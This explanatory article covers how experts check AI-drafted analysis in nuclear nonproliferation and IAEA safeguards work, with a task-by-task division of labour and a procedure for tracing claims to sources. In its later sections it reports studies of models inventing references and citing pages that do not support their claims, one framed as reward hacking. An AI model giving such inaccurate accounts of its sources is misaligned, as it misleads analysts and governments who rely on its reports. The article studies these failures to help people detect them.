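# How experts check AI-generated analysis in weapons nonproliferation work

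## Nonproliferation reports and the place of language models in writing them

Nonproliferation is the work of stopping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading to more states or groups. Much of this work involves written reports, in which analysts in governments, international organisations and research institutes explain to decision-makers what they have learned about a country's facilities, trade and research, and what they think it means. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, these analysts have been able to use a large language model ("the model" for short), an AI system trained on text that writes by predicting what comes next. The model can search, translate and summarise documents and draft the report. It can also add a false statement that reads just like the true ones, and an expert then has to find it.

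The best-documented setting for this is nuclear safeguards, the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material and facilities stay in peaceful use.

### The documents and their readers

An analytical report gathers evidence on a weapons programme or a trend and explains it. Independent research groups write many of these reports. In March 2026, two non-governmental organisations presented findings on North Korea's nuclear fuel cycle and weaponisation capabilities to diplomats and technical experts in Vienna, according to Open Nuclear Network's *VERTIC and ONN Present Multi-Year Project Findings on the DPRK’s Nuclear Programme* (2026). Governments sponsor others. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), which examines how AI might affect the spread of weapons over the next five to ten years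 and was written for officials who rank threats and allocate resources. A mistake in an analytical report can lead a ministry to worry about the wrong facility or a government to spend money on the wrong danger, and later reports that cite it can repeat the error.

A compliance assessment is a judgement of whether a state has met its obligations under a treaty or agreement. At the IAEA, staff analysts do the groundwork. The agency's vacancy notice for a senior open-source analyst requires at least ten years' experience in the nuclear industry or in nonproliferation. The duties include examining states' declarations for signs of noncompliance and helping to draft "State evaluation reports", which bring together what the agency knows about one country. Governments are the eventual readers. In the IAEA Director General's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* (2026), Rafael Grossi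 presented his report on Iran to the member states on the agency's board, four months after the agency had stopped all in-field verification there. An error in such a report can lead to accusing a state that has done nothing wrong or clearing one that has hidden something.

Mistakes can also affect individual inspections. *Open Source Information Analysis to Support IAEA Complementary Access Activities* (Kips, Stern and colleagues, 2017) described how open-source analysis helps the IAEA choose locations for complementary access, which are visits that inspectors use to test whether a state's declarations are correct and complete. If the analysis gives the wrong place name, inspectors may go to the wrong site while the host government watches.

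Scenario narratives are accounts of how a crisis or weapons programme might unfold. Trainers, planners and exercise designers write them for participants. *Large Language Models and International Security*, a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research primer by Puscas, lists planning, training and wargaming among the defence uses of language models. Researchers also use scenarios, and Bajema and Zarka held a workshop where people from government, academia and industry developed plausible near-term ones. The events in a scenario are fictional, so nobody can check them against a record. But the geography, engineering and law are real, and an official who learns a wrong reporting deadline in an exercise may carry it into an actual crisis.

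### Safeguards in outline

A state with a safeguards agreement declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. The agency then assesses whether the declaration is correct (what it lists exists and is as described) and complete (nothing is missing). Inspectors can check much of the correctness on site. In 2025 they carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, took nearly 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Completeness is harder to check because inspectors cannot count material in a building the state never declared.

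The agency therefore relies on more than its own visits. *Extracting the Signal from the Noise* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and colleagues, 2023), an account by IAEA staff, lists three sources: information the state provides, information from safeguards activities, and other relevant information such as open sources, satellite images and material from third parties. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, includes scientific papers, news articles, government records, trade databases and social media among open sources, and calls this material crucial for detecting possible undeclared activities.

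Satellite imagery is one example of how analysts combine sources. An analyst compares two images of the same site from different dates, identifies what has changed and checks the changes against the state's declaration. If a new hall appears beside a declared plant but is missing from the declaration, the agency asks the state about it. The agency acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues. Xinhua reports more than 2,800 for 2025.

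Subject-matter experts validate open-source information before anyone combines it with other information. It then goes to a State evaluation group, the team that weighs everything about one country, and eventually informs a safeguards conclusion. This is the IAEA's formal finding about that country's nuclear material and activities. Grossi has denied that a "mysterious AI platform" reaches these conclusions. Citizen Portal reported that he described AI as a tool for filtering and ordering sources, and said that human inspectors draw the conclusions.

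### A document's path through the open-source system

The IAEA's open-source work long predates language models. Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2009), in *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration*, wrote that it was playing "an increasingly important role" in safeguards. The agency has stored the information it collects in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS), since the mid-1990s. *OSIS 2.0* (Skoeld, 2018) describes how analysts in the early years searched the web by hand, saved pages as PDFs and ran scripts to upload them. A new version in early 2018 automated much of the collecting and formatting, but analysts still judged whether an item was relevant, which category it belonged in and who should receive it.

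Suppose a university team publishes a conference paper, in Portuguese, about refurbishing a laboratory at a research reactor. OSIS, which crawls the web continuously, finds the paper. The first step is to decide whether it matters for safeguards. The agency has built prototypes that predict and rank the relevance of new documents, and another that classifies each document by the part of the nuclear fuel cycle it concerns. An analyst then reviews, tags and annotates the paper.

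A model could translate the paper at this point. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists what the safeguards department wants outside help with, including efficient processing of material in many languages, some of it on a secure "airgapped" network with no outside connection. A model that runs only on a vendor's servers can't process anything on that network. The list also includes better reading of scanned documents, which matters because a misread digit will pass into every summary that draws on the scan.

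Months later a second analyst wants to know what research the country has published in this area. The existing search depends on exact terms, as Parada and colleagues point out, so a query with the wrong word for the laboratory misses the paper. A model-based search can match on meaning instead. The model could also summarise the paper, link it to related work and help assemble a report from the collection, as Parada and colleagues propose. In the last step, drafting, the model writes sentences that a State evaluation group may read.

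These uses fail in different ways. *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), a James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies primer for policymakers and diplomats, distinguishes predictive AI, which sorts and forecasts, from generative AI, which produces new content. If a predictive tool misfiles the Portuguese paper, nobody sees it, and the final report leaves out something it should contain. If a generative tool errs, the report may describe an experiment that the Portuguese team never ran. An expert may be able to catch the invented experiment by opening the paper, but noticing that a paper is missing takes a different kind of check.

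Bajema's primer is now mostly outdated as a guide to AI products. It encouraged people in the field to use generative AI, with advice on writing prompts and uploading documents and a worksheet for finding uses in their own offices. It also listed hallucinations first among the technology's "fundamental design flaws."

Skoeld ended his summary by asking how far automation can go before it makes the collection and processing of information less reliable. Language models have made this question more pressing.

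### How a language model produces text, and why it hallucinates

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. During its main training, developers give it an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the public internet, and adjust it until it gets good at predicting the next token from those before it. The result is a probability for every possible continuation. Puscas gives the example of "United Nations is an ___", where "international organization" comes out as the likeliest ending. To write a paragraph, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In symbols, the probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

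$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

That expression does not measure whether the passage is true. Models still produce many true statements because people write many true things repeatedly, and a model that has learned from their text will usually reproduce them. For example, a model completing the sentence "The country's additional protocol entered into force in ___" will supply a year. (An additional protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access.) If the training text often gave the date for that country, the year is probably right. If the country is small and the date appeared only twice, the model may well produce a year that fits the sentence but is wrong. This kind of error is called a hallucination, which is a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the sources.

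Developers then train the model further to make it more useful. In one common method, people rank sample answers, a second model learns from the rankings which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to adjust the first model. This reduces false answers but does not eliminate them. Puscas notes that mistakes and differences of opinion among the rankers are probably unavoidable. A ranker who has never read a safeguards agreement would probably also miss a subtle error in a description of one.

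Retrieval-augmented generation instead has the model answer from passages fetched from a chosen document collection. In the process Parada and colleagues describe, software cuts the collection into passages and turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the system finds the passages that best match it and adds them to the model's instructions along with the question. Staff can add or withdraw a document without retraining the model, and the analyst can see which passages the model received.

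That last feature helps reviewers most because it gives them a source to check for an assertion, though the assertion may still be wrong. Parada and colleagues say only that the method can "at least partially" mitigate the problem, and that its usefulness depends on the quality and organisation of the collection and on how the system searches it. If the collection doesn't contain an answer, the search may still return the closest match, and the model may base an answer on it. The draft can state that a facility exists when the source passage only describes plans for it. If the search doesn't retrieve a relevant document, nothing in the draft will show that it is missing.

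### Whether newer models change the picture

In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI with its safeguards staff. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), calls hallucinations "not just occasional errors but currently an inevitable feature of generative AI", which the participants attributed to the probabilistic nature of the models. They saw retrieval as a practical way to bring in specialist knowledge with references attached, and as cheaper than further training, which needs regular updates. They also warned that any information retrieval system that takes questions may return a wrong answer. As a partial remedy, they suggested improving factual accuracy with knowledge graphs, which are structured maps of how people, places and things relate. People would still have to validate the output, and AI could not recommend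 safeguards conclusions.

These are the views of a workshop, not measurements, and they are nearly two years old. The claim that AI "does not reason but generates patterns from data" already seems to describe an earlier generation of systems. The passage on hallucination also includes the word "currently", which allows that systems may improve.

The agency has since moved towards using AI more, because its workload is growing and budgets are tight. Its January 2026 priorities, which drew partly on the workshop, announced an initiative named "SGAi" to find and deploy uses for AI, with policies and governance to keep the use responsible. The IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026 / Scientific Programme* (2026), issued in February for the meeting that November, listed both the deployment of AI and the "operational oversight and lifecycle management of AI tools" as topics. According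 to Xinhua, the head of the safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, said at the opening that the operating environment was testing the agency's resilience and that the agency needed to be more innovative. None of these statements withdraws the 2025 judgement on hallucination or confirms that it applies to the models of late 2026.

Public error rates for current models on safeguards documents are hard to find. Today's models are far more capable than those of early 2025 but still produce text token by token, so experts can reasonably assume that hallucinations are less common now but that a long draft may still contain some. Even if errors are rarer, an expert doesn't know in advance which sentences contain them.

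### Why the field is hard for models and reviewers

A model does best on subjects that many people have written about openly, which is often not true of nonproliferation. Parada and colleagues found that relevant data is scarce even for satellite images, which are plentiful in general, because sensitive images are inaccessible, there are few historical examples, and a state might take any of several routes to a weapon. Labelling the images for training also takes experts' time. Text has a further problem. Puscas notes that some languages have much less training data than others, and a country's most revealing technical papers may be in one of those languages.

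States' declarations and inspectors' findings are largely confidential, so a commercial model is unlikely to have been trained on them. An analyst at a research institute who reviews the model's draft has not seen them either. If the draft asserts that a state declared a certain laboratory in a certain year, the reviewer may have no document to check the claim against.

Sources can also be deliberately false. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA safeguards symposium, treats this as a threat to open-source analysis, including the analysis of scientific literature. Parada and colleagues add that a state could use AI to forge satellite images, either to hide its own activities or to incriminate a rival. They cite an example from before AI, in which a Swedish state agency altered aerial photographs to cover the headquarters of a government organisation with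 trees and fields. Retrieval offers little defence, because a system can quote and cite a forged paper accurately and still repeat a false claim. The IAEA has long experience of questioning information from third parties, and its checks range from comparison with safeguards data to what its former head Mohamed ElBaradei described as "google searches and common sense".

Analysts and reviewers have few confirmed cases to practise on. An analyst who judges that a state has no hidden programme may wait decades to learn whether that was right, or never learn, while a weather forecaster finds out the next day. Bajema and Zarka found few historical cases or robust datasets on the combination of AI with weapons of mass destruction, so they relied on surveys, interviews and workshops with experts. That was a reasonable choice, but it means that a reviewer testing a forecast in this area is often comparing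 it with other people's opinions.

Last, nonproliferation reports use many ordinary words with special meanings. A "significant quantity" is a lot of something in everyday English, but in safeguards it is an accounting unit, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA cannot rule out the manufacture of a first explosive device. A model that has seen the everyday sense far more often can switch to it halfway through a paragraph, and the sentence will still read well. Errors with verbs are worse. "The agency could not verify the declaration" and "the state violated its agreement" are different findings with different consequences, and a model can turn the first into the second while tidying the prose of a summary. A reviewer who is an engineer with ten years in the industry will probably catch the wrong type of reactor but may miss the wrong verb.

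## Dividing the work between the model and the expert

An analyst who asks a model for a complete report has to check everything in it, from the spelling of a laboratory's name to the final judgement, so it works better to decide task by task whether to use the model. For each task, the analyst can ask how much harm an unnoticed error would do and how much work an expert would need to check the output. The model is a good choice when the harm is small or the check takes little work. When the harm is large and the check takes nearly as much work as the task, the expert should do the task.

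### Harm and the cost of checking

Only undetected errors do harm, because a reviewer can deal with the others in a few minutes. How much harm they do depends partly on where they appear. A wrong place name is embarrassing in a background paragraph but far more serious in an inspection file. Missing a real event is also worse than raising a false alarm. Slides from an IAEA working group on AI for surveillance footage note a "need to penalize false-negatives", which means building the tool to raise some false alarms rather than miss a real event. An inspector can dismiss a false alarm by watching the clip, but no one reviews the clips that the tool doesn't flag.

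How long a check takes depends on who does it and what kind of error they are looking for. An analyst who reads Portuguese can compare a translated paragraph with the original in a minute or two, but one who doesn't has to find a colleague. An expert can test a statement by opening the document it came from, but has to read everything the model read to find an omission. A full check on a summary of a 200-page file therefore takes the expert about as long as writing the summary without the model.

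A rough formula combines the two tests. Let $w$ be the cost of the expert doing the task alone, and $c$ the cost of checking and correcting the model's version. Let $q_h$ be the chance that a serious error survives in the expert's own work, $q_m$ the chance that one survives in the checked version, and $L$ the harm it would do, in the same units as the work. Delegating pays when

$$w - c > (q_m - q_h)\,L$$

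The left side is the work saved, and the right side is the expected extra harm. For an internal reading list, $L$ is tiny, so the decision depends on the time saved. For an accusation against a government, $L$ is so large that even a slight increase in the errors left after checking outweighs any time saved. Nobody can put a real figure on $L$ in that case, but the formula still shows that an office would need to measure those errors. If checked drafts contain fewer errors than the expert's own, delegating can be worthwhile even when it saves no time.

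### Seven tasks

For the common tasks in a nonproliferation report, the two tests lead to this division:

| Task | Harm from an unnoticed error | Cost of checking | Who does what, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | A missed document leaves a gap in the report. | Low for what the search found, high for what it missed | The model searches and ranks. The expert repeats important searches another way, because a list of results doesn't show what it lacks. |
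| Translating | A wrong word can change a finding. | Low for someone who reads the language, otherwise high | The model translates for a first look. Someone who reads the language checks the passages the report relies on, because errors elsewhere do little harm. |
| Extracting data | A wrong date or quantity spreads to every table that uses it. | Low if each value comes with its page number | The model extracts. The expert compares each value the report uses with the page, because this takes seconds. |
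| Summarising | The summary drops a key fact or a qualification. | Low for someone who knows the document, otherwise high | The model drafts and an expert who has read the document edits, because only that person will notice what is missing. |
| Drafting | A finding gets stronger or weaker in the wording. | Moderate with the expert's notes at hand, high without them | The expert writes the findings and the model writes the text around them, because the expert then has something to check the draft against. |
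| Weighing conflicting evidence | The report backs the wrong account. | High, since the expert has to weigh the evidence again | The expert weighs. The model may list where sources disagree, because the expert can check that list against the documents. |
| Reaching a conclusion | A government accuses an innocent state or clears a guilty one. | As high as the task itself, often with no known answer to compare | The expert concludes, because a proper check would save no work and someone has to answer for the result. |

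In practice, drafting and weighing evidence overlap. A model writing a paragraph about two conflicting reports has to put one first and choose a verb to introduce each, and in doing so it starts to weigh them. If the expert writes the sentence stating the finding before the model drafts the paragraph, a word-for-word comparison will show whether the model changed it.

Letting a model weigh evidence is risky because it can turn a few weak and contradictory sources into one smooth account. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* cites Jack Shanahan, the first director of the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who warned that using AI to combine disparate data "may create false confidence in the information" that leaders rely on. Shanahan was writing about military operations, where decisions are much faster.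 A State evaluation group has more time to go back to the sources, but it will only do so if the draft shows where they disagree.

Some of these tasks don't need a language model. Participants in the IAEA's January 2025 workshop recommended considering traditional, smaller and more transparent models for finding and classifying text, and noted that these sometimes perform better. A classifier's output is also easier to check than a page of prose, because an office can run the classifier on a few hundred documents that its staff have already sorted and count the mistakes.

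### Where the IAEA draws the line

According to the workshop's summary, AI has brought gains in identifying and prioritising open-source information and in reviewing surveillance footage, but it must not recommend safeguards conclusions. Under a disclaimer, the participants are responsible for these views, so the limit is not adopted policy. But the two IAEA directors who introduced the summary wrote that its insights would inform the safeguards department's internal policies and guidelines on AI.

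Banning a model from recommending conclusions is stricter than requiring a person to approve them. Under an approval rule, a model could propose that a state has no undeclared activities, and the evaluation team could sign off. Reviewers who start from a proposed answer may trust it too much, a problem known as automation bias. If the model proposes no conclusion, the team has to reach its own from the evidence.

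According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), Grossi was asked in October 2025 about Mosaic, a product of the data company Palantir. He said the agency did not use Mosaic to monitor Iran or any other country in a way that replaced inspections. This did not rule out other uses. He said inspectors draw the conclusions, based on their observations, analysis and cross-checked evidence.

Grossi probably made the remarks at the New York press conference of 29 October, which appears in UNifeed's *UN / IAEA GROSSI PRESSER* (2025). The video is a better source for his exact words than the Citizen Portal article, which is an AI-written summary and carries a notice that AI makes mistakes. The article quotes him as praising "the men and women of the IEA", but the IEA is the International Energy Agency, a different organisation.

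The IAEA is meanwhile moving to use software more directly in State evaluation. Its January 2026 priorities include "additional support tools" to make evaluation more efficient, and systems that help analysts notice significant changes in a country's nuclear fuel cycle. Such tools can influence the conclusion without breaking the ban on recommendations. If a ranking tool ranks the one revealing paper four-hundredth, the team will probably never read it. An office that uses AI to prioritise documents therefore needs to regularly check some of those ranked near the bottom.

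### Eighteen security analysts and fifty incidents

Few studies have measured how well this division works in nonproliferation, but computer security is a close parallel. After a suspected break-in, security analysts write a short summary that colleagues, auditors and lawyers will rely on. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could write this summary or help an analyst write it. They recruited 18 security analysts at Google, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience, and selected 50 real incidents that the company had closed in 2022 and 2023. The incidents were split equally among cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed passwords or keys, malware and phishing.

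In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the record of an incident and chose between two summaries labelled A and B. A colleague had written one at the time of the incident, and the model Gemini 1.5 Flash had written the other. Across 211 comparisons, the analysts preferred the human summary 128 times (61%) and the model's 83 times (39%). They found factual errors in the model's summary in 89 comparisons (42%) and missing details in 73 (35%). They also called it too long or too short in 35 comparisons and hard to read in five.

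The human summaries also had faults. In 87 comparisons (41%), the analysts credited the model with relevant details, many of which their colleague had left out. They faulted the human summary's facts in only nine (4%). Some of the model's omissions may come from its instructions. It was told to write two or three sentences suitable for a junior colleague and to avoid technical words. Senior experts complained that technical details were missing, most often for malware, where they preferred the human summary in 79% of comparisons.

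In the next experiment, analysts wrote 142 summaries of incidents that were new to them, 67 from a blank page and 75 by editing a draft from the model. They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts and changed a median of 27% of the text. Two analysts who had not yet taken part then compared the edited summaries with the original human summaries. In 150 comparisons, they preferred the edited version 116 times (77%) and the original 17 times, and rated the two equal 17 times.

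Kramer and colleagues compared the model's own summaries and the joint ones with human summaries, but not with each other. The 77% also overstates what the model contributed. Analysts had written the originals during a working day, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors returned to a closed case for an experiment. The 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch under the same conditions as the editors would have been a fairer comparison, but the two judges did not rate them. The edited summaries were also longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264, and judges who want complete summaries may favour longer ones.

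These kinds of error have close parallels in nonproliferation. One draft stated that a case had closed because no action was needed, when the analysts had closed it for lack of data. The same error in safeguards would change "could not verify" to "found nothing wrong". Another draft gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. In nonproliferation, a model might similarly mistake the name of a research project for the name of a facility. A third draft attributed a security analyst's advice to a support engineer, and a nonproliferation draft could likewise attribute one government's allegation to the IAEA.

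The percentages apply much less well to nonproliferation. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a 2024 model, and today's models should make fewer mistakes on a task this short, but checking would be harder. The Google analysts had every relevant fact in one record, written by colleagues who had no wish to deceive them, and the median analyst needed less than three and a half minutes to read it and compare two summaries. An analyst checking a report on a weapons programme can rarely count on any of these conditions.

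### Time saved and time spent checking

Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, expect large benefits from wider use of AI in nonproliferation. They write that language models could flag controlled items, investigate buyers, review "unprecedented volumes of transaction records" for anomalies and help customs officers screen shipments. They also cite work by US government laboratories on tools to identify illicit procurement and track research that might serve a weapons programme. They argue that the technology already exists but the incentive to build the tools is missing. They propose taxing AI developers according to the weapons risk their products create, and letting them offset the tax by building tools for nonproliferation. They give no measurements of how much time such tools save or how long it takes to check the results.

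Experts in nuclear security, the neighbouring field of protecting nuclear material and facilities from theft and sabotage, are more divided. *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025) reports the views of 15 specialists at US national laboratories. Several favoured language models for summarising complex documents, and some suggested using them to write training scenarios. One saw "no clear use case for LLMs at this point", and several worried about hallucinations in a field where false information can have serious consequences. These are opinions from a questionnaire and two discussions. One suggestion, to run scenarios that pit AI against people, would help to settle where AI helps and where it gets in the way.

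In the Google study, analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a model's draft and 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch. With so few summaries, this saving of about a fifth could be due to chance (p = 0.208). Both figures include the time spent reading about the incident, which may have been most of it. Analysts rated editing as easier than writing from scratch for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%. One analyst said that when the model makes things up, fact-checking takes longer than writing the whole summary would have. A quarter of the drafts needed almost no changes, but an analyst would have to check every draft to find them.

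In the formula, $w - c$ was about one minute per summary. To judge whether that minute was worth having, an office would also need to know how many errors remained after editing, which Kramer and colleagues did not count. In the first experiment, analysts faulted the model's facts about ten times as often as the human author's, which suggests that editors would have to repair roughly nine out of ten faulty drafts to match the accuracy of human-written summaries.

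Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what the model's work would replace. Suppose a licensing office receives 100,000 transaction records a year, ten of which are illicit, and a tool catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the legitimate records. Checking the roughly 1,000 flagged records at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours, compared with more than 16,000 hours to read every record. If the office currently reads only a small sample, the tool adds to its workload but finds cases that nobody would otherwise have seen. Pan and Cheng's examples are mostly of this kind, and their optimism about them is reasonable. When a model drafts a report that an expert would otherwise have written well, the gain is the expert's writing time minus the time spent checking. For long reports with many sources, that gain could be small or even negative.

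### When a team beats the better of the two

An office could also ask whether the expert and the model do better together than the better of the two does alone. The standard reference is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Teams tended to fall short of that benchmark on tasks that involved making a decision, and did relatively better on creating content. They tended to beat it when the person alone was better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better.

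A likely explanation is that a team does well only if the person knows when to overrule the machine. People who are better at the task can usually tell, while those who are worse sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of them tested systems much weaker than today's.

The newer results from Google fit the pattern. The task was writing, the analysts were better at it than the model, and the joint summaries compared well with human ones. The same division may not suit a stronger model. Where models are now better than the reviewer, such as in translating from a language the reviewer reads poorly, light editing may make the output worse. An expert adds most by bringing knowledge that the model lacks, such as what inspectors saw on site or how a particular ministry words its denials. There are too few confirmed cases of hidden programmes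 to establish whether experts or models judge them better, which is another reason to leave those judgements to people who can explain and defend their reasoning.

Experts may also lose skill if they stop doing the work themselves. One Google analyst valued writing summaries because it "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case". The analyst used that step to confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions and that the findings made sense together. An analyst who edits a finished draft can skip this check without noticing. Kramer and colleagues leave open whether AI summaries would free analysts for more interesting work or take away thinking that the job needs. They could not have measured a loss of skill, because most analysts wrote only ten summaries.

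The danger is probably greater for beginners. Junior analysts learn what a normal fuel cycle looks like in the documents by searching, extracting and summarising, and the two tests assign these tasks to the model. Without that practice, they may struggle to gain the long experience that the IAEA asks of its senior open-source analysts. The needs listed in the agency's 2026 priorities include training the next generation of safeguards experts and preserving knowledge as staff leave. Neither is among the 17 top priorities, though teaching staff about AI and other information technology is.

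As a low-effort precaution, every analyst, junior or senior, can write some summaries without the model. Kramer and colleagues suggest that experienced reviewers regularly check a sample of summaries, including some written without AI. If the reviewers also record the hours spent on each summary and the errors left in it, the office will have its own figures for the formula and notice if its analysts' unaided work starts to get worse.

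## Tracing each claim in a draft to its source

The reliable way to find false statements in a model's draft is to compare the draft with its sources. This takes time, so the expert has to decide which statements to trace and how much of the tracing to leave to software.

### The procedure

The unit of work is the claim, a single statement in a draft that an expert can check on its own. The steps go in this order:

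1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Mark the claims on which the conclusion depends. If one of these turned out to be false, the conclusion would have to change.
3. Open the source that the draft cites for the claim, at the cited page.
4. Confirm that the source exists, says what the draft claims, is still current, and is independent of the other sources cited for the same claim.
5. Correct the claim, qualify it or delete it.

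Suppose a draft states that a country refurbished the laboratory at its research reactor in 2023 and did not declare the work to the IAEA, citing a conference paper by the team that runs the laboratory. The sentence contains at least four claims: the reactor has such a laboratory, the team refurbished it, the work took place in 2023, and the country did not declare it. The paper may support the first three, but it can't show what the country declared. The conclusion depends on the fourth claim, because the refurbishment is a possible breach only if the country didn't declare it. An analyst outside the IAEA can't see the declarations, so they have to cut the claim or narrow it to something they know, such as that no public document mentions a declaration. An expert who checked the sentence as a whole would find a real paper about a real refurbishment and might approve it.

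In the last step, the expert revises the draft to match the source. If the source gives a different fact, the expert corrects the claim. If it supports only a weaker claim, for example that a building was planned when the draft says it was finished, the expert qualifies the wording. The expert removes any unsupported claim unless they can find another source. After changing a marked claim, the expert must check whether the conclusion still follows.

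### Invented sources and dead links

Early language models often invented their references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews the first study of the problem, in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references by hand and found that GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% and GPT-4 18%. Many of the fabrications joined a real author's name to a fictitious title, so a familiar name is weak evidence that a reference is real. The review also cites a test of four models in which the fabrication rate passed 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. Some of those references may have been real works missing from the registry the researchers used, but the finding is still relevant to analysts who write about countries on which little has been published.

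Models that search the web still cite pages that don't exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested more than 53,000 web addresses cited by ten AI search and research tools. Depending on the tool, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open. The researchers counted a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By that measure, 3% to 13% of the addresses the tools cited were invented. A Google research tool that cited 113 addresses per question had the highest rates of both dead and invented addresses.

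When a cited link doesn't open, the page may have been taken down, or the AI may have invented it. If the page was taken down, an expert can often find a copy in a web archive. But the archive may never have copied a page from a small country's atomic energy commission, so an expert who finds no copy should also search for the title before deleting the claim.

Software can fix most of these addresses. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them correct their own citations, and the share of dead links fell below 1% for all three. A smaller model repeatedly produced addresses that the checker had already rejected. The checker gave no clear result for 10% to 20% of addresses, often because of a paywall or a block on automated visits.

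References to books and papers are harder to check automatically. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automated check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not tell a work that doesn't exist from one that its databases don't cover. In borderline cases, the study counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but counts a real title listed with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists.

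In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) asked a GPT-4o-based assistant at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States for the top five publications on "micro reactors". One of the books it listed did not appear to exist, and another was real but had the wrong editor's name. Both count as fabricated under the rule, but an expert can correct the editor's name and then read the second book. Lybeck and colleagues do not mention that the list also covers the wrong subject. Judging by the assistant's own descriptions, the books are about small chemical-processing devices that share a name with small nuclear reactors.

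### Real sources that do not support the claim

This failure is much more common than invention in recent tools, and it is easy to miss because the link works. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions that called for cited reports. Software opened every cited page, and another model judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. More than 94% of the links worked for 12 of the 14 models. Among the leading commercial models, more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

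Those last figures probably make the citations look a little worse than they are. The judging model failed a claim whenever it was uncertain, and the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A claim can also be true but cite the wrong page, which is still a failure for the expert because someone has to find the right one.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on models' tool calls (separate actions such as searches) from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked. Newer models have since replaced both, and the two declines differ too much to predict how a third model would do. But an analyst shouldn't take a long list of sources as a sign of careful research.

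Errors in AI-generated reports come partly from how research tools pass information along. A typical tool runs several agents, which are copies of a model with separate jobs. One searches, another takes notes, and an "orchestrator" writes the report from the notes. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors in three open-source tools to the agent that introduced them. Agents that excerpted or summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, compared with 62% for an agent that summarised all the results of a search together. In one tool, Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in the final report. About three in ten of those were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults, such as leaving out one of the sources behind a sentence.

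A model did the tracing, and its labels matched human ones for 76% of 50 test sentences, so these percentages are approximate. The difference between one document and many is large enough to hold despite this imprecision, and it also appears with a different kind of tool. *MuninAI* (2026) describes an assistant that answers from a research group's own library. In tests with three models, the assistant invented no references to the library, but some claims lacked support, typically because the model had combined several passages. An expert short of time should therefore start with the sentences that combine sources.

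Analysts can also change the material they give the model. Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator raw excerpts instead of another agent's notes and told it not to use uncited information. Together, these changes raised the share of supported claims by about five percentage points.

### Outdated sources and shared origins

A source can match a draft's claim exactly and still be out of date. For example, a 2019 report may correctly state that a country has no additional protocol in force. If the protocol entered into force in 2024, a 2026 draft that cites the report for the country's current status is wrong, even though it quotes the report accurately. The expert has to compare the source's date with the date the claim is about, then look for a later version. If the draft describes the situation in 2019, the old report is the right one to cite.

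Shared origins are harder to notice because each citation passes when the expert checks it separately. Suppose a draft cites a newspaper, a think-tank report and a parliamentary speech as evidence that a facility exists. The speech relied on the report, the report on the newspaper, and the newspaper on one unnamed official. If three independent sources each had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, but with a single origin it is still 20%.

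The expert traces a claim to its origin by following each source's references back to someone who saw the site, took the measurement or held the document. Identical wording, or the same odd figure or misspelling in every account, suggests that the accounts share an origin. If all the sources lead back to one origin, the draft should cite it and describe it as a single source.

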